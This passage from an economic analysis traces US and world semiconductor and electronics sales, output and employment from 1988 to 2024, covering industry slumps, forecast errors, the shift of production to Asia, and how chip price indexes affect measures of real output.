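### Fewer jobs and more output, 1988 to 1994

Employment in American computer and electronic product manufacturing, which includes chips, fell 17%, from 2.00 million in 1988 to 1.66 million in 1994, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics. Over the same years the industry's dollar output rose 31%, from $218 billion to $286 billion, according to the bureau's *Computer and Electronic Products* (2025).

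Dollar output per job therefore rose 58%, from about $109,000 to $172,000. At the 1988 level of output per job, producing the output of 1994 would have taken about 2.6 million workers. By this arithmetic, higher output per job accounts for more than all of the job losses. But output per job can rise for reasons other than productivity, such as when a company buys a part abroad that its own workers used to make, or switches to more expensive products.

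The recession of 1990–91 explains part of the timing of the job losses. Dollar output grew only about 2% a year from 1988 to 1991, too slowly to offset the rise in output per job. But employment was already falling in 1989, and the largest annual loss, about 100,000 jobs, came in 1992, when output grew 6%. Almost half the total loss came after 1991, while output was growing more than 7% a year. Employers often keep cutting jobs for a while after a recession ends, but that alone probably doesn't explain three years of cuts.

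Cuts in military spending at the end of the Cold War fit this longer timing better. The Bureau's category includes makers of radar, guidance and navigation equipment, which depended heavily on military orders. Employment in semiconductors and components had recovered by 1997, but employment in the whole category had not, so the lasting losses were in finished equipment. This is consistent with defense cuts, but makers of finished equipment also include computer makers, and the totals do not show how many jobs each cause removed. The best-supported explanation is that rising output per job reduced employment, and that the recession and defense cuts made the fall steeper.

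By 1998 employment had recovered to 1.85 million, a little over half of the lost jobs had been regained, and the industry's dollar output was 83% higher than in 1988. Employment had stayed below its peak for ten years, which counts as a sustained decline, even though this was one of the industry's strongest periods of growth.

### The memory glut of 1996 to 1998

By 1995 Samsung was the world's largest DRAM maker, and two other Korean firms were in the top ten. No single country's firms could now restrain the growth of capacity. When supply overtook demand, firms responded almost entirely by cutting prices rather than output, because most of a DRAM maker's costs are fixed. Once a fab is built, making another chip costs little, so a firm earns more by running the fab and selling cheaply than by leaving it idle.

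Langlois and Steinmueller list DRAM sales by company, and the totals come to $40.8 billion in 1995 and $25.1 billion in 1996, a fall of 38%. The fall in price must have been larger if makers shipped more memory. Suppose they shipped 60% more bits in 1996 than in 1995. Then the price per bit would have dropped to 38% of its old level:

0.615 ÷ 1.60 = 0.38

All ten leading firms lost revenue, from 26% at Samsung to 50% at Texas Instruments. The firms outside the top ten together lost 62%.

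The effect on total chip sales appears in the WSTS figures, rounded here to the nearest billion dollars.

| Year | World chip sales ($ billion) | Change on year | Share of 1995 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 144 | – | 100% |
| 1996 | 132 | −9% | 91% |
| 1997 | 137 | +4% | 95% |
| 1998 | 126 | −8% | 87% |
| 1999 | 149 | +19% | 103% |

World chip sales fell by about $12 billion in 1996. DRAM sales fell by almost $16 billion, so sales of all other chips together grew slightly. The second fall, in 1998, was broader. The Asian financial crisis had begun the year before, and buyers were turning to cheaper personal computers. The Dutch trade paper Computable reported that Intel's operating profit fell 29% in the second quarter. Motorola and Texas Instruments gave up memory chips altogether.

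Sales stayed below their 1995 peak for three years, so this was a slump. Lower prices explain most of the fall, as they do for the fall in the dollar output of American component makers in 1998. According to IC Insights' *Semiconductor Industry Capex Forecast to Slump in 2019 and 2020* (2019), chipmakers cut capital spending by more than 10% during the slump, and spending rose by at least 45% two years after the cuts. The same had happened after the cuts of 1985–86 and 1992.

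The analysts whom Computable cited in 1998 expected no improvement in the DRAM market for two years. They saw a long cyclical glut, which is different from an end to the industry's growth. World chip sales reached a new high in 1999. Still, anyone who suspected in 1996 that the fastest growth was over would have been largely right about the next three decades. Sales grew about 17% a year between the peaks of 1984 and 1995, and about 5% a year from 1995 to 2024, before the AI boom pushed them up sharply.

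## World chip slumps from 2001 to 2023

World chip sales grew about 37% in 2000 and passed $200 billion for the first time. That November, the Semiconductor Industry Association forecast that sales would grow another 21.8% in 2001 and reach $319 billion by 2003 (Semiconductor Digest, 2000). Instead, sales fell by about a third in 2001, the deepest fall on record, and did not recover until 2004. Shallower slumps followed in 2008–09, 2019 and 2022–23, and forecasters misjudged each of them.

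### The crash of 2001

Monthly sales peaked in October 2000 and fell every month until September 2001, according to CIOL. The table uses the association's monthly figures, which are three-month averages and so smooth the fall. The October peak comes from Semiconductor Digest, the January and February figures from The Register's *World chip sales down 7% in February* (2001), the August figure from eWeek's *Chips Are Down, But Group Predicts Rebound* (2001), and the two December figures from Vision Systems Design's *Fourth quarter 2001 is first quarter without drop in chip sales*.

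| Month | World chip sales ($ billion) | Change from October 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2000 | 18.66 | – |
| December 2000 | 17.89 | −4% |
| January 2001 | 16.6 | −11% |
| February 2001 | 15.5 | −17% |
| August 2001 | 10.49 | −44% |
| December 2001 | 10.18 | −45% |

World chip sales in 2001 were $139 billion, 32% less than in 2000. Gartner, which counts sales differently, put the total at $152 billion and the fall at 33%, according to CIOL's *Global chip sales dropped 33% in 2001*. All ten of the largest chipmakers lost at least 10% of their revenue, and Intel, the largest, lost an estimated 22%.

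The fall was steepest in North America, at 44%, and mildest in the Asia-Pacific region, at 23%, according to The Register's *World chip sales down 32% during 2001*. DRAM suffered most among the main products. Its sales had reached $28.9 billion in 2000, by the figures in the Los Angeles Times (2001), and fell 61% to about $11.3 billion. (The Register calls this total "memory," but it fits DRAM alone.)

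Lower memory prices explained most of the slump of 1996–98, but in 2001 chipmakers also produced much less. The total area of silicon wafers shipped to them in the second quarter was 28% lower than a year earlier, according to *Second Quarter Silicon Wafer Shipments Decline*.

The crash began with communications equipment. Semiconductor Digest reported that demand in 2000 had grown fastest in communications and internet infrastructure. Phone and internet companies had borrowed heavily to build networks, and they cut their orders sharply when investors stopped lending. Sales of mobile phones and personal computers also weakened. The September 11 attacks explain little of the crash because monthly chip sales had already fallen 44% by August.

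Chip sales fell more steeply than chip use because buyers already held large stocks. George Scalise, the association's president, told the symposium recorded by the National Research Council that customers and distributors held about $15 billion of excess chips at the start of 2001. He called the slump cyclical, not structural, and said these stocks had largely caused it.

A rough calculation suggests that stocks explain less than half of the fall. Suppose the whole excess built up in 2000 and customers used all of it in 2001. Then they used $15 billion less than they bought in 2000, when sales were about $205 billion, and $15 billion more than they bought in 2001:

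(139 + 15) ÷ (205 − 15) = 0.81

On these assumptions, chip use fell by 19% while sales fell by 32%. Scalise said that nearly half of the excess stock had gone by the autumn. If the other half remained at the end of the year, use fell by 23%. Scalise was right that the stocks would run out and orders would recover, but in either case underlying demand fell by more than the 8% average fall in sales that Hutcheson found across the industry's downturns.

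Chipmakers had also built too much capacity. Their spending on equipment nearly doubled in 2000, and much of the excess capacity belonged to contract manufacturers. According to Scalise's figures, these firms were using only 30% to 40% of their capacity by the autumn of 2001, while chipmakers with their own designs were using more than 80%.

### Why the forecasts for 2001 failed

In October 2000, Dataquest forecast that worldwide chip sales would grow 27.5% in 2001. By May 2001 it had cut its forecast four times and expected a fall of 17%, according to Semiconductor Business News' *Worldwide chip sales to fall 17% in 2001, says Dataquest* (2001). That same month, WSTS forecast a fall of about 14% in 2001 and growth of about 14% in 2002. In October it changed these forecasts to a 32.1% fall and 2.6% growth, as Semiconductor Digest (2001) reported.

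The May forecast failed because it relied on a strong recovery later in the year. WSTS expected sales of $177 billion for the year. First-half sales were about $78 billion, so second-half sales would have had to rise 27%, to about $99 billion. Actual second-half sales were $61 billion.

Year-on-year comparisons misled at least one analyst in 2001. Monthly sales in February were 17% below their peak but still 5.8% higher than in February 2000, when the boom had not yet reached its height. Robert Castellano, president of the research firm The Information Network, noted in May that first-quarter sales were up 4.4% on the year. He concluded that a recovery had begun and predicted 10% growth for 2001, according to Semiconductor Business News' *Chip recovery has started, says analyst predicting 10% growth in 2001* (2001). Comparing sales with the previous quarter would have shown the slump months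 earlier.

### The recovery of 2002 to 2004

Sales barely grew in 2002, to $141 billion, and then rose to about $166 billion in 2003. Semiconductor Digest reported that they grew 28% in 2004, to $213 billion, passing their 2000 peak after three years below it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association came close to predicting this in November 2001, near the bottom of the slump, when it forecast sales of $218 billion for 2004, according to Vision Systems Design's *SIA forecasts chip market to total $218 billion in 2004* (2001). But other forecasts made closer to the recovery were too low. In October 2002, WSTS (2002) expected sales in 2005 to be slightly below those of 2000. This was in effect a forecast of sustained decline, with sales below their peak for five years. A year later, WSTS (2003) expected sales of $192 billion for 2004, about 10% less than actual sales.

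Industry leaders disagreed more widely about long-term growth. Scalise predicted that the industry would return to its historical growth rate of 17% a year for 10 to 15 years if it made the right investments. In remarks printed by Semiconductor Digest, AMD chairman Jerry Sanders called 2000 a bubble and expected growth of 8% to 10% a year.

Chip sales grew from $139 billion in 2001 to $299.5 billion in 2011, or 8% a year. At 17% a year, they would have reached about $670 billion. The 8% rate is at the bottom of Sanders's range, but it is measured from the lowest point of the slump. From the 2000 peak, sales grew only about 4% a year over the next ten years. The 2001 slump was temporary, but the industry never returned to the growth rate its leaders had considered normal.

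### The financial crisis of 2008 and 2009

World chip sales were already slipping before the worst of the financial crisis. They fell 2.8% in 2008, according to WSTS (2009), from about $256 billion in 2007. Memory makers had been losing money for more than a year because they had built too many fabs. After Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, orders for almost every type of chip dropped at once.

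Monthly sales fell 39% in five months, from $22.96 billion in September 2008 to $14.11 billion in February 2009, according to the WSTS data in joshuarrrr's *Global Semiconductor Billings (3 Months Moving Averages)*. Part of the fall was seasonal, because electronics makers buy most of their chips before the winter holidays and few in the weeks after. Sales in February 2009 were 31% lower than in February 2008. By either comparison, sales fell faster than in the first five months of the 2001 crash.

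Gartner repeatedly revised its forecast for 2009. The first two forecasts below come from TerraDaily's *Semiconductor revenue to fall again next year* (2008), the third from Gartner (2009), and the next two from *Semiconductor revenue forecast to fall 17 pct* (2009). domain-b's *Global semiconductor sales fell 10.5 in 2009* (2010) gives Gartner's figure for the actual result.

| Date of forecast | Forecast change in 2009 sales |
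|---|---|
| November 2008 | −2.2% |
| December 2008 | −16.3% |
| February 2009 | −24.1% |
| May 2009 | −22.4% |
| August 2009 | −17.1% |
| Outcome | −10.5% |

Gartner published its most pessimistic forecast in the month when sales were lowest. Other forecasts were even more pessimistic. *Industry Downturn Perspectives..Forward and Backward* (2009), a blog post on the website of the chip-design software maker Cadence, mentions forecasts of a 25% to 30% fall and of the "worst chip recession ever." A fall of that size would have reduced sales to between $174 billion and $186 billion. Sales actually fell 9%, to $226.3 billion, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Global Chip Sales Decline In 2009* (2010).

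The gloomy forecasts were reasonable if sales stayed near their February level of $14.11 billion. Twelve months at that level would have totaled $169 billion, 32% less than in 2008. But sales were low that winter partly because customers were using up their stocks. Cadence's post said that customers had filled orders from inventory between October and February and then needed newly made chips again. By March 2010, monthly sales were back above their September 2008 level.

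Some forecasters also expected lasting damage. Bryan Lewis, a research vice president at Gartner, said, "We believe that the financial crisis has reset the semiconductor market" (De Maesschalck 2009, *Gartner*). The firm did not expect sales to regain their 2008 level until 2013. Since sales had already fallen from 2007 to 2008, Gartner was in effect predicting a sustained decline, the second time in seven years that leading forecasters had wrongly done so. Sales instead rose 32% in 2010 to $298.3 billion, 17% above the 2007 peak.

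The recovery was faster than after 2001 for at least two reasons. Yearly sales fell only about a third as much, and the industry was less overextended when demand collapsed. According to Cadence's post, the earlier slump followed a very profitable boom that ended in 2000, whereas chipmakers had already had a hard year before the crash of late 2008. Many had cut back on new factories by then, so there was less spare capacity to absorb, except in memory chips.

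After the rebound, sales were almost flat in 2011, fell 2.7% in 2012, and reached a new high of $305.6 billion in 2013.

### The memory slump of 2019

The slump of 2019 began while the world economy was growing. Ford (2019), in *Semiconductor Cycle Analysis and the Outlook for Renewed Revenue Growth*, attributed it to falling memory prices. High prices for DRAM and flash had pushed chip sales well above their long-term trend in 2018, and memory's share of chip sales had nearly doubled since 2012, to 34%. When these prices fell, total sales fell too. The drop in the fourth quarter of 2018 was the second worst for a fourth quarter since 1978, after 2008.

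Sales fell 12% in 2019, to $412 billion, according to Armasu, in *Semiconductors Showed an Epic Slump in 2019*. Memory sales fell 32.6% even though makers shipped slightly more units. Memory sales were about $106 billion in 2019, judging by the growth rate and total for 2020 in ShareCG's *Global Semiconductor Sales Increase 6.5% to $439 billion in 2020*, so they must have been about $158 billion in 2018. All other chips together therefore fell by less than 2%:

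| | 2018 ($ billion) | 2019 ($ billion) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 158 | 106 | −33% |
| All other chips | 311 | 306 | −2% |
| Total | 469 | 412 | −12% |

Memory accounted for about nine-tenths of the loss. Sales of other chips reached a record in 2020, while total sales stayed below their 2018 peak until 2021.

Forecasters were slow to see this slump coming as well. The research firm IHS Markit's December forecast for 2019 was 2.9% growth, and its next was a 7.4% fall, according to I-Connect007's *Chip Forecast Takes a 10-Percentage-Point Downside Swing*. By July it expected a 12.5% fall, which was almost exactly right. Ford used the average length of earlier cycles to predict that growth would return in 2020, and it did. Ford was partly lucky, though, because this method could not have predicted the pandemic, which briefly disrupted the industry and then led people to buy computers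 for working and studying at home.

### The long slump of 2022 and 2023

The pandemic boom ended in the second half of 2022, when chip sales fell sharply, though sales for the whole year were still a record $573.5 billion. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Despite Short-Term Cyclical Downturn, Global Semiconductor Market’s Long-Term Outlook is Strong* (2023) attributed the downturn to inflation, geopolitical unrest and the lingering effects of the pandemic. After buying many computers, phones and tablets in a short time, households spent less on them.

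Chip sales fell for five quarters in a row up to the first quarter of 2023, the longest run since the research firm Omdia's records began in 2002, according to TechPowerUp's *Semiconductor Market Extends Record Decline Into Fifth Quarter* (2023). Memory sales again fell furthest, and their first-quarter total of $19.3 billion was only 44% of the level a year earlier.

Omdia's records start just after the crash of 2001, which weakens the comparison, but the 2022–23 run of quarterly declines was probably longer than the one in 2001 too. By the association's figures, quarterly sales fell slightly at the end of 2000 and steeply in each of the next three quarters, then were flat. Those four straight declines cut quarterly sales by almost half. The 2022–23 run did much less damage to yearly sales, which fell by about 9% in 2023, to roughly $520 billion, by SEMI's estimate.

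Hutcheson reported that forecasts for 2023 ranged from a fall of a few percent to one of more than 20%, and expected a small fall because chipmakers and their customers had become better at controlling inventories. Sales fell more than Hutcheson expected, but far less than the most pessimistic forecasts. In mid-2023, Samp (2023), an economist at the consultancy Oxford Economics, still expected a fall of 16.9%, followed by growth of just 5.1% in 2024. Sales grew by about a fifth in 2024, as demand for AI chips rose sharply.

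Forecasters were too optimistic at the start of each of these slumps, and in 2009 and 2023 they were too pessimistic after the bottom had passed. This was probably because they gave too much weight to recent orders, which exceed chip use when customers are building up stocks and fall below it when customers are running them down.

### Applying the five-year test

The table covers the world slumps since 1984 that show clearly in yearly sales. "Fall" is the change from the peak year to the lowest year. The next column gives the worst change in sales from one twelve-month period to the next. Its figures come from Ford's analysis of WSTS data, which ends in mid-2019.

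| Slump | Peak year | Fall | Worst 12-month change | First year above the peak | Years below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1984 | about 18% | −18.8% | 1986 | 1 |
| 1996–98 | 1995 | 13% | −13.9% | 1999 | 3 |
| 2001–03 | 2000 | 32% | −36.8% | 2004 | 3 |
| 2008–09 | 2007 | 12% | −19.7% | 2010 | 2 |
| 2012 | 2011 | 3% | −4.8% | 2013 | 1 |
| 2019–20 | 2018 | 12% | – | 2021 | 2 |
| 2023 | 2022 | about 9% | – | 2024 | 1 |

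WSTS data start in 1978, so there is no comparable figure for the 1975 slump. Ford also found that sales fell 8.2% in the year to February 1982, but they had recovered by 1984 at the latest. The yen's rise contributed a lot to the 1986 recovery. Based on figures in Dataquest's *Final Market Share Estimates* (1989), the yen was worth 43% more in dollars that year than in 1985. At constant exchange rates, sales might not have recovered until 1987.

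None of these slumps lasted close to five years, so the world industry has had no sustained decline in dollar sales since at least 1978. If the threshold were three years instead of five, the slumps of 1996–98 and 2001–03 would both qualify, and the industry would have spent six of the eight years from 1996 to 2003 in sustained decline.

There is some support for that description, because sales were lower in 2002 ($141 billion) than in 1995 ($144 billion). Only the boom of 1999 and 2000 separates the two slumps, and if Sanders was right to call 2000 a bubble, the industry's dollar sales were stagnant for most of a decade. Sales in 2004 were only about 4% higher than in 2000, while American consumer prices had risen by almost 10%. Inflation-adjusted sales therefore did not recover until after 2004, which brings the slump close to the five-year threshold.

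Real output had a much shorter slump. Scalise described price declines of 30% a year as normal. If prices fell by 30% in 2001, the change in real output was small:

0.68 ÷ 0.70 = 0.97

So real output would have fallen by only about 3% in 2001. If prices fell at a similar rate in 2002, it would have passed its 2000 level that year. This estimate depends heavily on the price index, but even if prices fell by only 10% a year, real output would have passed its old peak in 2003. The one- or two-year slump in real output matters more for forecasting how much computing power the industry can supply, while the three-year slump in dollar terms matters more for the industry's ability to pay for new factories.

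Quick recoveries like these also depend on how fast the industry grows between slumps. After a 32% fall, sales have to rise by 47% to regain their peak. At 17% a year, the rate that Scalise considered normal, that takes about two and a half years. At 5% a year, roughly the average between 1995 and 2024, it takes about eight. At a steady 5%, any one-year fall of more than 18% would keep sales below their peak for at least five years.

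Sales have so far grown much faster in rebounds than on average. They rose 28% in 2004, 32% in 2010 and about 20% in 2024. Rebounds are fast partly because customers rebuild their stocks, and partly because a new product has usually arrived to create demand. Customers will restock after almost any slump, but a new product is not guaranteed. Although the world data show no sustained decline, they include only a handful of recoveries, most of them from falls of less than 18%.

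### Products that shrank for a decade

Individual products have had much longer declines than the industry as a whole. DRAM sales reached $41 billion in 1995, after nearly doubling in a year. They were about $21 billion in 1999, $29 billion in the boom of 2000 and $11 billion in 2001. Sales of all types of memory combined were still below DRAM's 1995 peak in 2002 and 2003, so DRAM sales stayed below their 1995 level for at least eight years.

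DRAM's decline probably lasted far longer. WSTS put total memory sales in 2008 at $46.3 billion. DRAM could have exceeded its 1995 peak of $41 billion that year only if flash and other memory sales had totaled about $5 billion or less. Flash sales alone had been $10.6 billion in 2000. DRAM sales were therefore very likely lower in 2008 than in 1995, while total chip sales had risen by more than 70%.

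DRAM makers produced much more memory during this decline. Scalise said in 2001 that a bit of memory cost about 5% of what it had in 1995. DRAM sales in dollars had fallen to about 28% of their 1995 level, so the number of bits sold had risen more than fivefold:

0.28 ÷ 0.05 = 5.6

PC sales went through a long decline in both units and dollars. By the usual trade counts, annual shipments fell from a peak of roughly 360 million in 2011 to 260 million in 2018. The pandemic lifted them to about 340 million in 2021, but they fell to around 250 million by 2023. World chip sales still rose by more than 70% between 2011 and 2023, because phones, cars and data centers needed more chips and each PC contained more memory.

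Shipments of hard drives, which store data on spinning magnetic disks, fell even further, from about 650 million in 2010 to fewer than 150 million in 2023. Some of the lost business went to chipmakers, because flash-memory drives replaced hard drives in most new laptops.

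## The long decline of US electronics production and jobs since 2000

American factories produced $458 billion of computers and electronics in 2000, $297 billion in 2016 and $373 billion in 2024, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics. World chip sales recovered from the 2001 crash within three years, but in 2024 American electronics output was still 19% below its 2000 peak. Employment fell further, from 1.84 million jobs in 2000 to 1.03 million in 2024. This is a sustained decline by a wide margin in both dollars and jobs. Whether real output also declined depends on one suspicious year in the data and on how economists measure chip prices.

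### When the output and jobs disappeared

Most of the decline came early. The table divides it into three periods, using the Bureau's dollar output series and job counts from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Period | Dollar output | Jobs | Number of jobs lost | Dollar output per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | −28% | −26% | 476,000 | −2% |
| 2003–2010 | 0% | −20% | 275,000 | +25% |
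| 2010–2024 | +13% | −5% | 56,000 | +19% |

Nearly 60% of the job losses came in the first three years. The crash of 2001 started the losses, but it doesn't explain why the jobs never came back. World chip sales passed their old peak in 2004, when American electronics output was still 24% below its own peak.

Measuring from 2000, the peak of a boom, makes the decline look larger. But output in 2024 was also 5% lower than in 1997, before the boom's final, most extreme years. US consumer prices rose by about 82% between 2000 and 2024, so the industry's output in 2024, adjusted for that rise, was worth less than half as much as in 2000.

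Employment never regained its 1988 peak of 2.00 million, so by the strict test the decline in jobs has lasted since then.

### Chips and components

For semiconductors and other electronic components, the Bureau's readily available dollar figures begin in 2020, so calculating the fall since 2000 again requires multiplying jobs by output per worker and by price. In U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics data, the employment index fell 42% between 2000 and 2024, from 188.8 to 108.7. Output per worker, calculated by chaining together the yearly changes, rose by a factor of 2.59. The price deflator fell from 228.0 to 99.2, or to 0.435 of its old level.

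0.576 × 2.59 = 1.49

1.49 × 0.435 = 0.65

Real output of US electronics rose by about 49% between 2000 and 2024, but dollar output fell by about 35%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Sectoral Output for Manufacturing* puts dollar output at $99.3 billion in 2024, which implies about $153 billion in 2000.

Some of these series come from April 2025 releases and others from June 2026, and the Bureau revises its figures between releases. The mismatch seems to matter little, since the same calculation gives dollar output for 2020 to 2023 within about 2% of the published figures.

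### The strange fall of 2012

A bigger problem is that much of the 35% fall happened in a single year. In 2012, output per worker dropped 25.5%, employment was flat and prices fell 5.5%, which implies that dollar output fell by about 29%, from roughly $118 billion to $83 billion. Output per hour fell by about as much as output per worker, from 120.3 to 89.8 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Productivity for Manufacturing*, so shorter working hours don't explain the drop.

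A real collapse of that size would have been worse than 2001 and hard to miss. Yet the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Semiconductor Industry Posts Near-Record Sales Total in 2012* gives a fall of just 1.5% in chip sales in the Americas. Regional sales don't track production, so American output could still have fallen. But world sales fell only 2.7%, and it seems unlikely that factories would lose three-tenths of their output in such a mild year and keep all their workers.

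The source data for official industry statistics changed a great deal around 2012. In mid-2011, according to the Federal Reserve, the Census Bureau discontinued its Current Industrial Reports, which tracked production in detail. The next Economic Census, a survey of American businesses conducted every five years, covered 2012, but its results came late. The Bureau of Labor Statistics made its first estimates for 2012 without them, using production trends from the Federal Reserve and a monthly survey of shipments. The Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2014) reported that most of the source data for its own 2012 benchmarks were unavailable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics later moved its productivity figures to a new industry classification.

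The Census Bureau (2014) counted 90,244 people in semiconductor manufacturing in 2012, 38% fewer than in 2007. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts used by White House economists are about twice as high, between 180,000 and 190,000 throughout the 2010s. That gap is too large for the two agencies to have been counting workers at the same factories. Most likely the Census Bureau had stopped classifying some workplaces as chip plants, perhaps because they designed chips or managed production done elsewhere.

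The 2012 fall therefore seems to come mostly from a change in how output was counted. If dollar output actually stayed flat that year, and every other yearly change is correct, output in 2024 was about 8% below its 2000 level, not 35%. But the 35% figure could still be right if the workplaces that dropped out of the series in 2012 had stopped making chips years earlier. In that case the loss was real, but the series records it in the wrong year.

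Later census figures are inconclusive. The Census Bureau valued shipments from chip plants at $72.2 billion in 2012, but its *Latest Census Data on Employment and Shipments in Semiconductors Manufacturing* gives $52.7 billion for 2018 and $58.7 billion for 2021. The Bureau of Labor Statistics series for chips and components, however, show almost no change between 2012 and 2018.

However, the sustained decline in dollar output was already evident before the 2012 break. In 2011, the dollar output of American chip and component plants was 23% below its 2000 level, and it had been below that level for eleven years.

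### Production moved, and the companies stayed

The American share of world chipmaking fell quickly between 2000 and 2013, but American capacity grew. *Measuring Manufacturing* (Houseman, Bartik and Sturgeon, 2015) compares capacity in those two years, using market research that covered all major fabs. The figures below are in thousands of wafers a month, converted to eight-inch equivalents. The shares are of the total for all the countries and regions the paper lists.

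| Location | 2000 | 2013 | Growth | Share in 2000 | Share in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,178 | 2,043 | 1.7 times | 19% | 13% |
| Taiwan | 722 | 3,137 | 4.3 times | 12% | 20% |
| South Korea | 1,262 | 3,570 | 2.8 times | 21% | 23% |
| China | 58 | 1,274 | 22 times | 1% | 8% |

American fabs could process 73% more silicon in 2013 than in 2000. World capacity grew to 2.6 times its 2000 level, so the American share fell by a third. The word "decline" is misleading for the fabs themselves, because they expanded, but more slowly than their competitors, though they did earn less money.

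Much of the shift came from contract manufacturers, also called foundries, which spare design companies the cost of building a fab. Foundries had 41% of the world's capacity for logic chips in 2000 and 65% in 2013, and most of them were in Asia. Among companies that made their own logic chips, such as Intel, the US share of capacity rose from 18.4% to 22.5%. But the United States had only 3.1% of foundry capacity in 2013. As foundries' share grew, the US share of all logic capacity fell from 12.8% to 9.9%.

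Memory production stayed mostly with companies that both design and manufacture chips, but the largest of these were Asian and built most of their fabs at home. The American share of memory capacity therefore fell from 15.5% to 8.9%.

Assembly of finished equipment moved abroad more completely. Houseman and colleagues report that American plants assembled about 12% of the world's personal computers in 2001 and 5% in 2012. Taiwanese contractors such as Quanta and Foxconn assembled PCs in China for American brands such as Apple and Hewlett-Packard. The work that remained in the United States was mainly for government and school orders that required domestic content, along with some last-minute configuration of desktop machines. By 2012 the country had a trade deficit of $38.3 billion in PCs. Its imports of servers also rose, from $2.9 billion in 2002 to $13.1 billion in 2012, as it built huge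 data centers for the internet.

Once assembly had moved abroad, manufacturers had less reason to ship chips to the United States. The American share of world chip imports fell from 8.4% to 3.6% in the same ten years, while China's rose from 15.3% to 41.6%. American chip exports also fell, from $26.3 billion to $20.5 billion, although world exports more than doubled.

American chip companies kept about half of world chip sales throughout this decline. At a constant half, their sales would have grown from about $100 billion in 2000 to $315 billion in 2024. Over the same period, the dollar output of chip and component plants in the United States fell from about $153 billion to $99 billion. The plant figures include circuit boards, other components and foreign-owned plants, so only the trends are comparable. American investment in semiconductor and component research rose from $14.2 billion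 in 2000 to $57.6 billion in 2022, according to DBnomics' *Semiconductor and other electronic component manufacturing*.

### How fast did chip prices fall?

The Bureau's figures imply that the real output of American chip and component makers passed its 2000 level in 2004, after a slump of only three years. But output reached a new peak in 2011 and was still 5% below it in 2024, which, taken at face value, is a sustained decline.

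The Federal Reserve produces its own index of real output for the same industry, and the two indexes have diverged. Both equal 100 in 2017.

| Year | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 118.0 | 120.6 |
| 2022 | 124.1 | 130.7 |
| 2023 | 123.9 | 135.4 |
| 2024 | 124.4 | 144.4 |

The left column comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Real Sectoral Output for Manufacturing* and the right from the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production*. Between 2021 and 2024, output grew 5% by one index and 20% by the other. The Federal Reserve index rose another 14% in 2025, while output per worker on the Bureau's measure rose only 5.6%.

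Different price indexes are a likely cause, because the Federal Reserve builds its own for semiconductors. The Bureau's dollar output rose 11% between 2021 and 2024, and its deflator rose 5%. If the Federal Reserve started from the same dollar output, its 20% growth would mean that prices fell by about 7%. So the agencies may disagree about whether chips of a given quality became more expensive or cheaper. They may also count different sales, in which case prices explain only part of the gap.

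The two standard ways of measuring chip prices can give very different results. A *matched-model* index tracks the price of the same chip over time. Suppose a processor sells for $200 two years in a row, and in the second year its maker introduces another that is twice as fast at the same price. The matched-model index shows no change, because the old chip's price stayed the same and the new chip has no earlier price to compare. But the price per unit of performance has halved, since $200 now buys twice the performance.

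The method works well as long as makers cut the prices of old chips when better ones appear. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel found in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2017) that Intel largely stopped doing this, at least in its posted prices. Every desktop processor it introduced in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within a year. The share fell to about 60% for those introduced from 2004 to 2009, and to about 20% for later ones.

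Their alternative is a *hedonic* index. It uses a regression to estimate how a chip's price depends on its performance, and then how much the price of a given level of performance changed from year to year. They measured performance with standard benchmark tests and preferred to use only prices from early in each chip's life, because later posted prices could differ from what customers paid. The table gives average yearly changes in desktop processor prices.

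| Index | 2000–04 | 2004–09 | 2009–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official producer price index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Hedonic, by performance, early prices | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Hedonic, by performance, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Hedonic, by technical features, early prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |

The official index almost stopped falling after 2009, while the preferred one kept falling as fast as before. The main challenge to that result is the index in the last row, which is based on features such as clock speed (the number of basic steps a processor takes per second) and also shows a marked slowdown. Byrne and colleagues argue that this index misses real improvements. Clock speeds stalled after 2004 because chips were overheating, so Intel put several processing cores on each chip, and benchmark performance kept rising.

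Their case against the official index is stronger than their case for any particular replacement. The average posted price of newly introduced processors fell 11% a year from 2000 to 2013, with no sign of slowing toward the end, even before adjusting for better performance. A correct index should therefore have fallen faster than 6% a year. The exact rate is less certain because Intel does not publish the prices customers actually pay, and estimates range from 14% to 42% depending on the method.

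This matters a great deal for real output. Processors were about half of American chip shipments. If their prices fell 42% a year instead of 6%, an index in which they have half the weight would understate the growth of real output by about 27% a year. On the Bureau's figures, real output in 2013 was 0.705 of its 2011 level, including the suspect fall of 2012. Correcting two years of growth gives:

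0.705 × 1.27 × 1.27 = 1.14

On that assumption, real output rose 14% over the two years. With the 27% price decline from the third row of the table, it would have fallen 9%. Removing the 2012 break has a similar effect. If dollar output was flat that year, real output had a four-year slump after 2012 and set a new record in 2017. Either correction alone could eliminate the sustained decline in real output, and there are good reasons to make both. Real output probably grew, but slowly compared with the 1990s, when it often rose by more than 20% a year. The processor study ends in 2013, so it can't show which agency is right about the years since 2021.

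### Real output as a measure of industrial health

Houseman and colleagues accept that computers improved enormously, but think that counting that improvement as growth in output gives a false impression of American manufacturing. If this year's computer counts as several of last year's, a factory that assembles the same number of machines with the same staff records a huge rise in output.

The effect is large enough to change the growth rate of manufacturing as a whole. Real value added in computers and electronics, meaning output minus purchased inputs, grew 22% a year from 1997 to 2007, while no other branch of manufacturing reached 5%. Computers and electronics accounted for only 10% to 13% of manufacturing value added, but without them manufacturing grew 1.2% a year instead of 3.6%. In 2011, real value added in the rest of manufacturing was about 5% lower than in 2000. IndustryWeek's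 *No, American Manufacturing Isn't Really Booming* reports that value added in electronics alone had risen 45% since 1997 in current dollars and 699% after price adjustment.

This criticism is consistent with the finding that official indexes understated the fall in processor prices. Estimating how much computing power American factories supply requires the full quality adjustment, and the official figures after the mid-2000s probably contain too little of it. Dollar output, jobs, capacity shares and trade are better evidence of whether companies still want to manufacture in the United States, because real output can rise sharply when engineers in California design a better chip, even as the factories around them close.

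### Offshoring or automation

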